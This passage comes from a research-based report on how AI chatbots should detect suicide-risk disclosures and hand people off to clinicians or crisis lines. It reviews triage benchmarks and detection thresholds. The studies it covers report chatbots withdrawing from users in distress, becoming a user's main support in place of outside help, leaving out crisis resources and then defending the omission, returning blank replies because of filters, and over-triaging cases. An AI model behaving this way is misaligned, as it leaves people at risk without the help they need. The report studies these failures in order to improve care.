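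A milder form of withdrawal can have the same effect. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and colleagues (2025) worked with practicing therapists to assess an open-source model. The model appeared to withdraw as users disclosed more risk factors. It also often failed to acknowledge what they had disclosed, which a user could take as dismissal.

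Judd and colleagues scored a model's replies and did not follow real users, so their study can't show that people disclose less afterward. No-suicide contracts make such a drop plausible, because patients asked to agree to them also learned that some answers were unwelcome. According to Insel, there is also little evidence that displaying a helpline number is effective. A system that refers the person elsewhere and ends the conversation therefore loses the chance to help, and the person may never use the referral.

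### Why the handoff should still be prompt

An AI that keeps talking can also do harm. It can't see whether the person has been drinking or is already hurt, it doesn't have a clinician's duty of care, and a general chatbot can't phone anyone. The longer a suicidal person talks to a chatbot, the longer they may be in danger without anyone who could reach them knowing.

A supportive conversation with a chatbot can calm someone enough that they put off calling anyone and come back to the chatbot the next night. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across 17 chatbots). Programs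 that train the public in suicide prevention instead teach trainees to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it, without becoming their main support.

Because withdrawing and delaying are both dangerous, the AI should make a warm handoff, in which it keeps talking with the person and uses the conversation to bring in a human. If the person refuses, it should ask why. They may be afraid of the police, the cost or upsetting their family, and each fear calls for a different offer of help. Chatbots rarely ask. In Nepal and colleagues' study, they urged outside help in 8,818 replies but asked what was standing in the way in only 2% of them.

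### The costs of escalating too readily

Over-triage can do lasting harm when it leads to force. Saltz and Leibowicz offer only the first-hand accounts of police visits mentioned earlier, and give no figures for how often the visits end badly.

*Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* reports that as many as 74% to 80% of patients admitted involuntarily felt coerced, as did 22% to 25% of those who had agreed to admission. But one study in the review *Involuntary admission in Norwegian adult psychiatric hospitals* found that only about half of involuntary patients felt coerced. Some patients in that review said they later understood why staff had used coercion.

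Coercion can also damage trust. *Perceived Coercion Among Patients Admitted in Psychiatric Wards* notes that coercive treatment can leave patients distrustful and less engaged with mental health services. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* cites research that linked formal coercion to poorer long-term adherence to treatment. In *An Exploratory Study about Factors and Outcomes*, patients who felt more coerced in hospital had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and were less satisfied with their treatment, but their risk of suicidal behavior over the next five years was not significantly different.

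These studies can't fully separate the effects of coercion from those of severe illness, because the sickest patients are the most likely to be coerced. They also followed people who were already in hospital, not people a chatbot had flagged by mistake. Still, the harms are serious enough that an AI should not trigger a police visit just because someone mentions a wish to be dead. The risk of losing someone's trust matters much less when they plan to die tonight.

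### Should an AI sort people by risk?

Clinicians disagree about whether to assign risk levels. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the objection that someone labeled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone labeled "high-risk" may no longer be in distress and may suffer in the mental health system. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* notes that clinical guidelines advise against using risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people, and recommend a full assessment of the person's situation and a safety plan.

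An AI still has to respond differently to a passing wish to die than to a plan to attempt suicide tonight. It can choose its next step based on what the person has just said, and change course when the answers change, without predicting who will die. The three cases below follow that approach.

### A passive wish to be dead

A retired teacher who cares for her husband is using a chatbot to plan meals. She writes, "Some nights I'd be happy not to wake up." The chatbot should say that this sounds exhausting, then ask whether she has had thoughts of ending her life. She replies, "No, nothing like that. I'm just so tired."

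The chatbot should ask how long she has felt this way and whether anyone knows. It can mention a helpline in one sentence, then help her work out whom to tell and how to get a few hours' rest. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) gives a model similar instructions for posts with elevated risk: a warm reply, a direct question about safety, a helpline number, and encouragement to contact a trusted person or a professional.

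Directing her to support and a routine appointment is usually enough here. A general chatbot can help her write to her doctor. A clinic's own tool should offer to book a visit within the week and, with her permission, tell the doctor what she said. Nobody needs to alert her family or the police.

Someone who says they have thoughts of ending their life, has attempted suicide before, or won't answer when asked about suicide should talk to a human the same day. The same applies to a child, and a parent or another trusted adult should usually be involved, unless the child is afraid of that person.

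### Active thoughts without a plan

The man with the job application has said he thinks of ending his life "sometimes," but "not tonight." The chatbot should thank him for telling it, then ask whether he has thought about how he would do it, whether he has what he would need, and whether he has ever attempted suicide. If he answers no to all three, the chatbot can ask what makes tonight different from the worse nights. If he says his brother called, the chatbot can include the brother in the first draft of a safety plan.

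He should have the chance to talk to a human that night. A provider-run tool should offer a warm handoff to the clinician on duty, and a general chatbot should suggest a crisis line and offer to stay while he contacts it. If he would rather wait, the provider's tool should arrange for a clinician to call him the next day, and the general chatbot should help him tell his brother or book an appointment. It should also suggest putting anything he might use to hurt himself out of reach now, in case he feels worse another night.

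If he refuses, it isn't clear how hard the chatbot should press. Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they also found that the most persistent chatbot mostly repeated its referral and rarely asked whether the user was safe. They note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, so a refusal should not reassure anyone. The chatbot should ask what worries him about talking to someone, make a smaller request, and return to the subject before the conversation ends.

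A person who discloses suicidal thoughts needs a human at once if they have a past attempt, have been drinking, or can no longer say that they will be safe tonight. If they already have a therapist who knows about these thoughts and will see them in the morning, the chatbot can help them prepare for that appointment, but it should still ask whether they will be safe tonight.

### A plan with intent tonight

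Suppose a student tells her university clinic's AI that she has decided to kill herself tonight and has what she needs in her room. The AI should immediately page the clinician on duty and tell the student that it has done so. Its messages should be short. It should ask whether she has already hurt herself and whether anyone is nearby, and ask her to leave the room and go to that person. If she has hurt herself, the clinician should call an ambulance while the AI asks her to call one too.

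The AI should make a warm handoff to a clinician, passing on the person's location and what the person has said. It should not then try to write a full safety plan or explore why the person feels suicidal.

A general chatbot can't page anyone. It should ask the person to call emergency services or a crisis line now, or to wake a roommate who can, and it should keep talking with them while they do. It must not pretend that help is on the way. The rules in *Risk and Refusal* forbid a model from claiming that it has contacted anyone or promising confidentiality. If the company has human reviewers, the system should send them the conversation immediately.

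If she goes to a friend's room and agrees to talk to the clinician, the clinician may decide that she doesn't need the police or an ambulance. The AI should not make that decision, even if she writes that she feels better and asks it to forget what she said.

The hardest question is what to do if a patient refuses all help or stops replying. Some argue for a forced rescue because a crisis often passes, and rescue gives her the chance to change her mind. Others argue that police at her door could frighten or injure her and stop her from ever telling anyone again. A trial to settle this would have to leave some people in immediate danger without help, which would be unethical. If the clinician believes the patient is about to attempt suicide and can't reach her any other way, sending someone is the better choice. The clinician should ask for a mental health crisis team instead of the police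 if one can get there in time, and should phone the patient the next day.

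## How well can the need for a human be detected?

To hand over at the right time, a clinical AI has to recognize that someone needs a human now. It doesn't need to predict whether that person will attempt suicide in the coming months or years, which is a separate and much harder task. When the man with the job application remarks that his family would do better without him, the AI needs to notice the remark and find out what he means.

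### Predicting who will attempt suicide

In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behavior. The factors predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and the predictions had not improved over that time. A companion analysis by the same group, *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), drew on 159 studies with an average follow-up of 9.4 years. Even a factor that accurately predicted suicide over nine years would be little help in deciding whether someone needs to talk to a human right now.

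Many researchers hoped that machine learning would do better by combining many details from each patient's records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of these algorithms, covering 35 million records, and found them no better than the older risk scales. In studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms flagged as high-risk only 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 46% of those who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Only about 6% of the flags for suicide and 17% of those for self-harm were correct.

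Detection is difficult partly because many people share the same risk factors. The review *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* lists earlier attempts, hopelessness and drinking among the factors that predict suicide attempts in adolescents, but most adolescents who feel hopeless or drink never attempt suicide.

Suicide is also rare, even among patients at high risk. Spittal and colleagues worked out how a fairly good algorithm, one that flags true cases ten times as often as non-cases, would perform in different groups:

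| What the algorithm predicts | How common it is within a year | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Another episode of self-harm after such treatment | 16% | 66% |

Self-harm is harder to predict over a shorter period because fewer people harm themselves in that time. About 6.5% of people do so within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. A forecast for the next day or two would be the most useful to a clinician, but also the hardest to get right.

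These results support the guidelines that advise against using risk scales. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives the same advice for care after self-harm and, according to Spittal and colleagues, recommends that a mental health professional assess every patient's needs instead. The US Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioral health services for suicidal ideation. The two recommendations are compatible because asking people whether they are thinking of suicide now is different from scoring their future risk.

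A clinical AI should follow the same distinction. If a hospital's tool has access to a record of a patient's past suicide attempt, it has good reason to ask sooner and bring in a human more readily. It should never use a low risk score to withhold a human from someone who asks for one.

### Where to set the threshold

Recognizing a crisis from what someone has just written is easier than predicting one, but false alarms are still a problem. Only about 12% of the flags from the hypothetical detector in the first section were correct. Even so, a flagged user was about 80 times as likely as the average user to be in crisis, while an unflagged user's chance was about 0.015%.

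Whether a 12% chance justifies a handoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in crisis, L_f the cost of a needless handoff, and L_m the cost of missing someone who needed one. If the AI hands off, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × L_f. If it does not hand off, the expected cost is *p* × L_m. Handing off is the better choice when:

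*p* × L_m > (1 − *p*) × L_f

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > L_f ÷ (L_f + L_m)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless handoff, the threshold for handing off is a 1 in 51 chance of crisis, or about 2%. A user with a 12% chance is well above it.

| How many times worse a miss is than a needless handoff | Hand off when the probability of crisis is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
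| 50 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

The harm from an unneeded handoff or a missed crisis depends on the form of handoff, so an AI needs more than one threshold. A 2% chance of crisis may justify a message from a nurse, which does little harm if unneeded, but a police visit needs a much higher probability because an unneeded one can do lasting harm. The harm attributed to a miss should include only what the handoff would have prevented. If few people call the helpline number on the screen, failing to show it does less harm than failing to connect someone to a counselor.

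The formula uses a fixed value for the harm of a false alarm, but that harm grows when staff are overloaded. If reviewers already have more flagged conversations than they can read, every false alarm makes someone in real danger wait longer.

Asking a direct question takes little time and lets the AI estimate the probability of a crisis more accurately before involving anyone else. Suppose 10,000 people each make a vague remark, such as that they can't see the point anymore, and 100 of them (1%) are in crisis. If the threshold for a handoff is 2%, the remark alone doesn't justify one. The AI then asks each person whether they are thinking of suicide. If 80% of those in crisis say yes, and so do 5% of the others, 80 of the 575 people who say yes are in crisis, or 14%, which is well above the threshold. Of the 9,425 who say no, 20 are in crisis, or 0.2%, which is well below it.

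If the AI asked the same question of the 11,335 users the imaginary detector flagged, a user's chance of being in crisis would rise from 12% to 68% after a "yes". After a "no", it would fall only to 2.8%, which is still above the threshold, so the AI should keep offering a human. These response rates are invented for the example. If only half the people in crisis admitted it, the chance after a "no" would be 6.6%.

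Human counselors don't always ask about suicide risk either. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that guidelines for crisis counselors suggest at least three questions to assess it, but that services vary widely in how consistently they follow the guidelines. An AI could at least ask these questions every time.

### Detectors already in use

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, lets patients message their care team about anything from an appointment to a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that detects the crisis messages. A filter first selects messages containing any of 275 words and phrases that often appear in crisis messages. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability that each selected message is a crisis. Every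 ten minutes, the system posts the likely crises to a channel where specialists review them.

To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, the team settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. That threshold is right only if the model's probabilities are accurate, so the team looked for the cutoff with the lowest total penalty for errors on messages that people had labeled, and ended up using 1%. None of the six was described as a patient, although patients bear much of the harm from both missed crises and false alarms.

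In October 2022, the system screened 102,471 patient messages, of which about one in 180 was a true crisis. It caught 97.5% of the crises, and 66% of its flags were correct, compared with 12% in the imaginary example. Its flags were more accurate mainly because the filter and model together raised so few false alarms. Every day that month, the system left at least 99.4% of non-crisis messages unflagged.

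These results probably overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. Swaminathan and colleagues counted a missed crisis only if staff later found it by the usual route, so crises that everyone missed do not appear in the figures. They also counted ambiguous messages such as "I'm so depressed" as crises, which makes a flag more likely to count as correct. In an earlier test, many of the messages came from patients who had a crisis within the following week. The detector still caught 99% of the crisis messages, but it also flagged 88% of the others. It can easily tell a crisis from a question about a prescription, but has much more trouble picking out the urgent message among several from an unhappy patient.

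The gain in speed is more convincing. Before the detector, messages waited more than nine hours for a response on average. Afterward, a specialist typically reviewed a crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes, most of which passed before the system posted it. However, the researchers measured the time until a specialist reviewed the message, not until someone reached the patient, and did not test whether fewer patients came to harm.

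Crisis lines can't always answer everyone, so they use similar models to decide whom to answer first. In 2020, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could answer only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts. Crisis Text Line, which offers counseling by text message, used a model to move people at high risk up the queue. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the median wait for these people fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th-percentile wait fell from 35 minutes to 11.

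Ranking a queue is one of the safest uses of detection, because everyone in the queue is already waiting for a human and a false alarm only moves someone forward. The main danger is that people in crisis whom the model misses may wait longer than if counselors had answered in order of arrival, so a helpline that ranks its queue should also limit how long anyone can wait.

Staff who see too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), written largely by employees of the health technology company Verily, presents a filter designed to catch subtle signs of crisis without overwhelming staff. The filter performed well on messages labeled by experts, but its developers say it still needs testing on patient data before anyone uses it in health care.

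### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it could tell people how urgently they needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 medical cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. For each version, they asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately, which produced 960 responses.

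ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged cases that needed only home care in 65% of responses, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, ChatGPT Health recognized an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

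The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner, which links to the 988 lifeline. They wrote two versions of seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, one with normal test results and one without. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which had no bearing on the danger.

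In the three scenarios where the patient was actively suicidal and had thought of a method, only one of the six versions triggered the banner. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method. Girish Nadkarni, a senior researcher on the study, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

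The study is strong evidence that the banner was unreliable, because irrelevant information switched it off completely. It is weaker evidence that the banner generally worked backward, because seven scenarios are too few to establish a pattern. Whether or not the banner appeared, ChatGPT Health advised the 27-year-old to see someone within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 responses, which the physicians considered acceptable. But a person in crisis may notice a banner and not read several paragraphs of advice.

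### How much of the error came from the test?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the original researchers asked the question. Those researchers made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and told it not to ask anything first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one variant of each of the 60 cases to six other models and changed the format.

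| Format | Emergencies under-triaged by the six models |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |

In free text, the models often gave conditional advice. For the diabetic patient without test results, they typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The language models used as scorers classified this as "within 24 to 48 hours" and therefore as under-triage. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies considered most of them safe, and did not agree that the asthma case had to go to an emergency department.

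This is good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It does not show that the product was safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health and tested other models. Conditional advice also works only if the patient reads all of it and can follow it. Their criticism doesn't affect the findings about the crisis banner, since whether a banner appears doesn't depend on how the reply is scored.

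Later results are better, but none directly retests ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new free model performed about as well as its most advanced ones on the company's own health tests. Mount Sinai said in February that its researchers would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Until someone does, it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the banner.

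### Good at ranking, poor at drawing the line

The ChatGPT Health study included few psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases, covering problems such as suicidality, psychosis and eating disorders, and asked 15 chatbots how soon each person needed an assessment. The chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their other errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent, which made up 97% of all errors.

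They did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week but were not in immediate danger. They chose the right level for only 20% of these cases and rated the rest as too urgent. This fits the finding above that chatbots agree less with clinicians about intermediate suicide risk than about the extremes. Clinicians find these cases difficult too. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time on average.

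The chatbots mostly ranked the cases correctly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. A simple correction to each chatbot's answers improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies, though it was tested only on reworded versions of the same cases. A hospital could therefore improve a tool by adjusting its thresholds to suit its own staff and patients, without waiting for a better model.

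A clinical AI system should not rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers a human should check. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including those for all 23 emergencies they missed. In many of these, the chatbot recognized that the person was getting much worse but detected no suicidal intent or violence, so it treated the case as less urgent. An AI that screens only for suicidal statements can miss someone who is too confused or psychotic to stay safe.

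Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant. The larger limitation is that each chatbot received a complete account of the case in one message, typically more than 500 words long, and few people in a crisis write like that.

### From written cases to real people

An Oxford study shows how much can go wrong when chatbots move from written cases to conversations with people. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, while others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. The results below are from Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

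| | Identified the condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full written case | 95% | 56% |
| Person talking to a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Participants often left out important details, and small changes in wording could produce very different advice. The chatbots also made mistakes that a better question might have prevented. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the chatbots often suggested the right condition at some point, but by the end of the conversation the person no longer considered it likely. Andrew Bean, who led the study, described a two-way breakdown in communication.

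The researchers also had another chatbot play the patient, and the tested chatbots did much better than they had with people. Developers often use simulated patients because they are cheap and never get upset, but a good result with one is weak evidence about real patients. The chatbots tested included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the Oxford participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is ashamed or frightened probably leaves out more than they did.

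The gap could be smaller for a crisis disclosure, since a plain statement such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight" needs no medical knowledge to understand. But it could be larger if the person only hints, because a hint is easier to miss and the person may be waiting to see how the AI reacts before saying more.

### Detecting a crisis turn by turn

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz et al., 2025) tested whether language models can tell what kind of crisis someone is in and whether it is happening now. Mental health professionals labeled 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including active suicidal thoughts, passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, and marked each crisis as ongoing or past. Timing matters for a handoff because someone describing a suicide attempt from ten years ago may want to talk about it without being in danger now.

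The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave the same labels as the professionals for 82% of posts, and GPT-5 did almost as well. A majority vote among three models raised this to 85%. The models had trouble separating active from passive suicidal thoughts. When an 18-year-old who had lost their home wrote that they didn't know if they would do it, GPT-5 labeled the thoughts active, but the professionals labeled them passive because the post mentioned no method or plan. For a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question, this mistake is less serious than missing the thoughts.

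The scores may slightly favor the models because an expert rechecked 131 posts where the original labels differed from those of GPT and Claude, but apparently not the posts where everyone agreed. The recheck could therefore correct labels that wrongly counted against the models, but not mistakes that the models shared with the professionals. A bigger problem in practice would be that Gemini's content filter blocked 14 posts, so the model returned no usable answer for them. When a filter blocks a message, the detector should send the conversation to a human, because that message may be the most worrying one.

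The professionals also labeled a crisis only when the post gave clear signs of one, whereas Cerebral counted ambiguous messages as crises. A remark like the job applicant's might count as a crisis under Cerebral's rule but not under the rule in *CRADLE BENCH*. Comparing two detectors' accuracy fairly therefore requires checking how each study defined a crisis.

A Reddit post is complete when someone reads it, but a conversation develops. The detector has to check each new message along with what came before, and every check is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-message conversation is:

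1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Reducing the error rate to one message in a thousand would bring that down to 3%. The true figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. Still, a detector that performs well on single messages can interrupt many ordinary conversations.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) shows that the number of alarms also depends on the choice of model. Three language models checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis and agreed on all but 6.8% of them, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 only 10.7%. A company that switched from GPT-5 to Claude could increase its reviewers' workload by half without meaning to. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they are right, since all three may miss the same hints.

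An alert-and-confirm rule is one way to limit false alarms without missing early signs. A possible sign of danger raises an alert, and the AI asks the person a direct question without yet involving anyone else. The AI confirms the need for a handoff only if the person's answers or later messages make the danger clear enough. This rule applies the threshold calculation by setting a low threshold for asking and a higher one for bringing in a human.

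In the job applicant's conversation, the first few drafts of his application raise no alert, but his remark about his family raises one, so the AI asks whether he is thinking of ending his life. His answer, "Sometimes. Not tonight," confirms the alert. If he had ignored the question and asked for another draft, the alert should have stayed open, and the AI could have helped with the draft and then asked again. The AI also needs to remember the remark if he returns the next day, perhaps through a short safety summary.

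The confirmation step should never delay help for someone whose need is already clear. A message like the student's, which states a plan and the intent to act on it tonight, is enough both to raise the alert and to confirm it.

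## How do current language models respond to crisis disclosures?

Researchers have graded language models' replies to thousands of invented crisis messages. The newest general models rarely give dangerous replies to a plain statement of suicidal intent. They are less reliable at directing people to the right human help and at noticing danger when someone only hints at it or asks for help with a task.

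### From refusing questions to grading replies

Early tests often checked whether a chatbot would answer a dangerous question. In a 2025 study, McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions at the highest risk level, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. At the middle levels, the clinicians' rating made little difference to whether a chatbot answered.

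*Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, graded chatbots' whole replies to crisis messages. A chatbot should refuse to give suicide instructions, but counting refusals doesn't show whether the rest of the reply helped. The evaluation used 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violent thoughts and other crises. Five models answered each message three times, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

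GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them markedly more often. All five relied on stock phrases and handled indirect signs of danger poorly. Several are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so the results provide little evidence about the best models of the time. Each message also came without any earlier conversation for context.

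Judd and colleagues used longer conversations and found that OLMo 2 32B withdrew as signs of suicide risk accumulated, offering fewer invitations to keep talking. Counting refusals would have missed this failure or even scored it as a success. The study's 43 practicing therapists and trainees assessed only that model, so the finding may not apply to commercial models.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

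The most detailed recent test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 conversations covering 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and grief. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of each conversation.

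The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all of the other 419. The user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies, and only the model's last reply counts toward the score.

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, such as giving the number of the 988 lifeline. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then revised them. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Across all 718 conversations, the finished rubrics contain 6,901 criteria. The clinicians also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 to show how much it mattered in that conversation. Three LLM judges decide by majority whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is:

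conversation score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric has three criteria: giving the lifeline number (weight 18), acknowledging the person's pain (12), and suggesting something that could calm the person now (10). A reply that does only the first two scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and an empty reply scores zero. A model's overall score is its average over three attempts at each of the 718 conversations.

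Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored lowest, at 41.2%. Sample replies edited by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. A good reply can therefore meet nearly every criterion, but nobody has tested how a crisis counselor would score without seeing the criteria.

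Average scores also don't show how rarely a reply met every criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
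| Give the right crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at giving useful help. A typical reply was kind but offered too few steps that might help the person get through the next hour. One model offered such steps far more often than the median, so the others are probably not limited by the technology itself.

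The low score for disclaimers matters less. Most rubrics include disclaimers because the drafting prompt called for them, and they carry only about 5% of the total weight. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could also take "I'm not a clinician" as a brush-off.

### Recognizing a crisis without giving the right help

For a handoff, the most important result is what Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap. They took the conversations in which a reply met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, then counted how many of those replies missed at least one criterion for resources:

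recognition-action gap = recognized conversations that miss a resource criterion ÷ all recognized conversations

The 25 models recognized the crisis but missed a resource in 12,824 of 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%. Even Muse Spark 1.2 missed a resource in 15.9% of the conversations in which it recognized the crisis. Researchers have reported the same pattern on VERA-MH, another test that uses simulated conversations.

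When a model missed a resource that a clinician had asked for, it usually still offered some help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 such conversations. The model had encouraged the person to contact a human in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. The help was often too general, such as a suggestion to talk to a professional when the clinician had asked for a particular service or safety step. In 8% of the sample, none of the help was adequate to the danger.

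If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to a human in about 2% of all conversations in which they recognized the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). That is far less alarming than 35.3%, but still a serious failure for the people concerned. The 2% figure also excludes the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model missed at least one criterion for recognizing the crisis. Llama 4 Maverick met only about a fifth of those criteria.

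These figures measure signposting, which means telling the person whom to contact. The models could do no more than this because they had no way to page a clinician or transfer the person to anyone. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone would reach a human.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify what their replies lacked. They showed each of 22 models one of its own replies beside a clinician's reply that met a criterion the model had missed, and asked which was the better message to send. They then showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the missed criteria, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better message.

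When the missing item was a crisis resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations defended leaving it out. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model wrote its original reply. Style also accounts for part of the preference, because models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it (34.0%) than when a clinician had (10.4%). Still, the result suggests that many omissions come from the models' standard for a good reply rather than an inability to understand the instruction. The experiment can't show whether the models' standard or the clinicians' is better, which is a clinical question.

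### When the reply is blank

Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 7.5% of its attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the reply. Its replies were blank in 34.2% of attempts when the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% when the conversation was about suicide planning. Many blank replies also came in conversations about psychosis and trauma.

Rein and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to access the model had installed the filter, and people using the Claude app may not encounter it. Claude Fable 5.1 returned blanks in only 1.7% of attempts and scored higher overall than the earlier version (71.6% compared with 69.4%), but the gain came from answering more often. In the conversations that both versions answered, the newer one scored about two points lower.

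Every blank reply would have passed a test that counted refusals as safe. But a blank reply may be worse for a person in crisis than a clumsy answer, because it gives them neither comfort nor a number to call.

### Checking the judges

An LLM judge is useful only if clinicians would usually reach the same verdict. Rein and colleagues had three licensed clinicians grade replies to 75 of the conversations, which gave 2,908 verdicts on individual criteria. They then tested all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 language models and kept the panel whose verdicts best matched the clinicians': Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

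They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

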